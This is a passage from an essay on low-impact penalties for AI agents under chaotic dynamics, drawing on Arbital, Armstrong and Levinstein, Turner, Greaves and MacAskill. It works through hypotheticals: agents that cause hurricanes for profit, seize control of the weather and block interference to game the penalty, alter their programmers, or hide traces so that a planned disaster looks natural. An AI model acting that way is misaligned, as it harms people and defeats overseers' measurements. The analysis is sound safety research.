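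Unfortunately, the planned delay also gets a tiny share, because it leads to the hurricane only in combination with what everyone else did. A designer could instead treat the agent's policy of steering the hurricane as its contribution. That policy would have succeeded whatever the others did, so if hurricanes are rare there, the agent's share is close to 100%.

The legal test of directness works badly here. Only ordinary air comes between the email and the hurricane, so the hurricane counts as a direct result unless a court calls it a freak coincidence. Foreseeability gives the right answer in both versions, and so does asking whether the harm is among the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A rule that ends responsibility at any free human choice would wrongly excuse an agent that arranged traffic delays so that a particular murderer would be born.

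As with the forest fire, the time weight excuses both versions, while the probability weight separates them by using what the agent could predict.

### When every action has the same penalty

Arbital's article on low impact, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes two dangers of a penalty that ignores what the agent can predict. The first is that the penalty stops guiding the agent's choices, as it did for the robot whose model had a variable for every particle. If anything the agent does eventually rearranges the atmosphere as much as possible, every action except doing nothing receives the same penalty $\lambda M$, where $M$ is the maximal impact.

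Suppose an agent sells generators. An advertising campaign would earn it a reward of 30 units, and a hurricane that cut off a city's electricity would earn it 50. If the penalty $\lambda M$ for either action is 10, the agent nets 20 from the campaign and 40 from the hurricane, so it causes the hurricane. If the penalty is more than 50, it does nothing. No value of $\lambda$ makes it choose the campaign. As Arbital points out, if the agent is going to move all the air molecules anyway, it might as well move them to where it wants them.

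The other danger is that the agent takes control of the weather. It could lower its penalty by steering the weather back to its baseline, the course the weather would have taken if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the disturbed weather would add one unit a day to the penalty for ten years, or about 3,650 units. If building and running a control system would add only 500, the agent would build it. Chaos makes control easier, since a small correction is enough if it comes early.

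This agent would have enormous power despite its low measured impact. It would have to reproduce every hurricane in the baseline, including ones it could easily have prevented, and stop anyone from interfering with its equipment. Arbital describes even more extreme hypothetical cases, in which an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the baseline, or alters its programmers so that they do what they would have done if it had stayed idle.

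A designer can't solve both problems by adjusting $\lambda$. A higher weight gives an agent that can control the weather a stronger reason to do so, and it may stop an agent that can't from doing anything at all.

### Coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that chaos can give a trivial act a large effect. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins a very close election. They don't think the breakfast should count as high-impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close.

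Their main proposal begins with coarse-graining, which means treating two worlds as the same if they agree on a long list of chosen variables. This excludes the positions of single atoms, but chaos also affects coarse facts, such as who wins an election or whether a hurricane hits a city. Both can depend on something as small as what a person eats for breakfast.

Making the variables even coarser by averaging over long periods goes too far, because it hides large, deliberate effects too. An email sent today will hardly affect the average air pressure in Dhaka over thirty years, but neither will a cyclone that someone creates on purpose. If the cyclone lowers the pressure by 50 hectopascals for one day, the thirty-year average falls by less than 0.005 hectopascals.

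So Armstrong and Levinstein also compare probabilities, and ask what one could predict in advance from knowing that the AI is on. This handles the breakfast example, since nobody could have predicted the breakfast's effect on the election. However, their formula has a flaw. It takes the largest difference in probability for any complete list of values, and with many variables every complete list is extremely improbable, so even the largest difference is tiny.

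Suppose there are 100 variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. With the AI off, each possible list of results has a probability of $2^{-100}$. If the AI forces the first variable to be 1, half of the lists have a probability of $2^{-99}$ and the rest have 0. The largest change in any list's probability is therefore only $2^{-100}$. If the first variable is whether a hurricane hits a city, the formula fails to detect the AI's effect on the hurricane. Comparing each variable separately gives a difference of 0.5 for the first one. Armstrong and Levinstein say other versions of the formula could work as well, and a designer worried about hurricanes should use one of those.

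They also consider defining low impact as undetectable impact. If no trace remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had little impact. To formalise this, they compare two hypotheses, that the AI was on and that it was off, and ask how much evidence about the future an ideal observer would need before one fits more than ten times better than the other.

This test can also miss a planned hurricane. If a city has a 20% chance of a hurricane in an ordinary year and the AI makes one certain, the hurricane is only five times as likely with the AI on. The observer would need further evidence, so an AI that hid its other traces could cause a disaster that looked natural.

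### Effects that the agent can foresee

A penalty that uses predictions should compare the probabilities of outcomes, not average the differences between outcomes, as the example of the clumsy visitor and the vase showed. The agent then gets no penalty for an accidental delay if the city's chance of a hurricane is 10% with or without the delay. Keeping chance events the same in both worlds, which was the other remedy in the visitor example, doesn't help here because the weather diverges even if no chance event differs.

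Naiff and Goel defend measuring predictable impact because people who talk informally about side effects usually mean effects they can predict to some extent. But the same action then has a different impact depending on how well the agent can predict its effects. Suppose two agents each switch on a wind farm at noon, and in each case this causes a hurricane to hit a city 25 days later. One agent can forecast only two weeks ahead, so it estimates a 10% chance of a hurricane whether it acts at noon or waits an hour, and it gets no penalty. The other predicts a 70% chance if it acts at noon and 10% if it waits, so for a harm of 100 units its penalty is 60.

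Better forecasts may therefore make agents responsible for more of their downstream effects. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting data for GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The forecasts then had some skill for 33 days, more than twice the usual limit of about two weeks. These adjustments require knowing the later weather, so nobody can yet use the method for real forecasts, but the result suggests that the two-week limit may not be fixed.

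An agent that can forecast accurately may still be unable to predict the effects of its own small disturbances. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors don't grow rapidly in accurate AI weather models, as they do in physics-based models. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast events. They also compared official versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI model. The version that predicts a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one that predicts an hour at a time for only 2.0 days, but tiny errors grew much more realistically in the hourly version. An agent that chose its model for accurate forecasts might therefore underestimate the effect of a late email on the weather.

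Penalising the better forecaster more is reasonable if the aim is to shape behaviour, because that agent could have avoided the hurricane by waiting an hour, while the other had no way to tell whether waiting would help. But both wind farms caused a hurricane, so causation can't be defined as predictable impact. Penalising predictable impact also gives agents a reason to avoid forecasting, or to leave risky actions to a system that can't forecast.

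A designer could instead use a fixed reference forecaster, but as with any fixed model, an agent that knows more can plan hurricanes that the forecaster doesn't predict. A perfect forecaster would predict every storm that follows from every email, so the rule would become the but-for test again. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI's limited ability to predict chaotic systems helps to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. This limit helps less as the AI improves.

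Arbital's objection is that a rule about foreseeable impact confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it. Would such a rule allow an agent to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt? Suppose the poison will kill one person in a city of a million, and the agent can't predict whom. Each resident's risk rises by one in a million. A penalty that ignores such small changes would ignore the poison. But adding up the risks gives

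$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$$

expected death, and a penalty based on this total would count it in full. The late email raises some people's risk and lowers others' in ways nobody can predict, so it doesn't change the expected number of deaths. The objection therefore defeats a rule that requires identifiable victims but not one that adds up expected harm. However, the designer has to specify that deaths are what to add up, and the agent may not know that the substance is poisonous.

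### Attainable utility

Turner's attainable utility preservation instead penalizes an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Because that ability is an expected value, an accidental delay leaves it almost unchanged, even though it changes the later weather. Equipment to control the weather would let the agent do many new things, so the penalty discourages the agent from building it.

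The penalty is less reliable if the agent can already steer hurricanes. Suppose the only other goal in the set is for the agent to remain switched on. A hurricane in a distant city doesn't affect that goal, so causing one adds nothing to the penalty. If the set also includes a goal that requires the city to stay intact, the hurricane makes that goal harder to achieve and the penalty increases. The designer has to hope that the goals are varied enough for every possible disaster to interfere with at least one of them. The penalty still depends on forecasting, since an agent that can't predict a hurricane can't tell which goals it will affect.

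### Cluelessness

Consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, has a similar problem. James Lenman argued in 2000 that most consequences of anything we do are unforeseeable, so we are almost entirely clueless about which acts have the best consequences. Greaves notes that the problem isn't limited to consequentialism, because consequences matter to some extent under any plausible moral theory.

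One reply is that effects fade with time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to "the furthermost ripples on a pond", which quickly shrink to nothing. Attenuation here is a factual claim, not a decision to give remote effects less weight. Greaves rejects it because a change in who is conceived leads to further changes in who is conceived later, so the number of people affected grows with each generation.

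Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to answer another reply, that good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose an act has $n$ unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The average size of the total is then about $0.8\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 effects that is 80 units, far more than the one unit of good the act was supposed to do. So Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

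Her own reply is to compare expected consequences. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and only the foreseeable effects remain. Comparing probabilities removes unforeseeable effects from an impact penalty in the same way.

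Lenman objects that the reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any possibility. The principle can give contradictory results. If we know only that a book's cover has one colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, but dividing them into ten colours gives 1/10. Greaves thinks the principle is much less problematic than Lenman supposes. That seems right for the old lady, where any story about helping her has an equally likely counterpart about walking past.

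But Greaves identifies complex cases, in which indifference doesn't apply. Suppose an AI agent can make shipping much cheaper. More trade may make poor countries richer, but it may also spread diseases faster. These possibilities aren't symmetric, and we may have no idea how to weigh them. A penalty for expected effects would then be a precise number based on a guess. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

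### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that unforeseeable effects are even worse for people who reject consequentialism. Many of them believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons to benefit them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Almost anything we do will indirectly cause many harms and many benefits that we can't foresee.
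2. We have no reason to expect more benefits than harms.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits.
4. If we do nothing, we merely allow whatever harms occur.
5. So we should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and a death you cause counts twice as much as a life you save. Rolling then has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$ lives, so you shouldn't roll. They think driving to the supermarket is much the same, because the drive changes who is born, which eventually causes some fatal accidents and prevents others.

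An impact penalty with an inaction baseline produces the same paralysis if it counts actual effects, since only doing nothing has no impact. A penalty for changes in probability avoids the paralysis, because driving to the supermarket doesn't change the expected number of road deaths, apart from the ordinary risk of an accident on the way. Someone who accepts the third and fourth steps can't give this reply, because they think causing a death is worse than allowing one even when the two are equally likely.

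MacAskill and Mogensen consider six objections and find none of them very plausible. One is that we don't do harm if the causal chain passes through other people's voluntary acts. Even if that is true, it rules out only some of the harms, since a driver who causes a crash through a moment's inattention hasn't chosen to crash. Another is that unforeseeable consequences don't matter morally. This is easier to accept for a penalty than for a moral theory, because an agent can't learn from penalties to avoid harms it can't predict.

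One could also deny the fourth step by replying that someone who stays motionless is still part of causal chains running far into the future, and so doesn't merely allow what happens. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes this reply, and MacAskill and Mogensen are sceptical of it. The same question arises for an AI agent, since people will act differently if it stops answering them. An inaction baseline assigns no impact to idleness, but this is a convention for computing a penalty and doesn't show that idleness has no effects.

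MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a way out in which we try to improve the very long-term future. If the expected benefits are large enough, they outweigh the unforeseeable harms, so we may act, but morality becomes very demanding. This would be a terrible rule for a low-impact agent because it would allow the agent to act only when it was trying to change the whole future.

### Counting only proximate consequences

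The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003) suggests a simpler limit, under which only proximate consequences determine whether an act is right. Suppose you give a friend some steak knives. The pattern on them unforeseeably reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. He would be alive if you had given her spoons, but most people would say that she caused his death and you didn't. On this view, his death isn't a consequence of your gift, so you don't have to predict it or anything else that follows from a later voluntary act or a coincidence. The encyclopedia calls the view undeveloped but worth considering.

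Excluding effects that depend on later choices or coincidences would prevent paralysis, because most unforeseeable effects do. It would also excuse an agent that accidentally caused a hurricane by sending an email late, provided that the right combination of winds counts as a coincidence. But those winds wouldn't be a coincidence for an agent that delayed the email to cause the hurricane. The same delay, followed by the same hurricane, would then have different consequences depending on what the agent knew. A lawyer can accept that, but it is awkward for a consequentialist, who judges acts by what they bring about.
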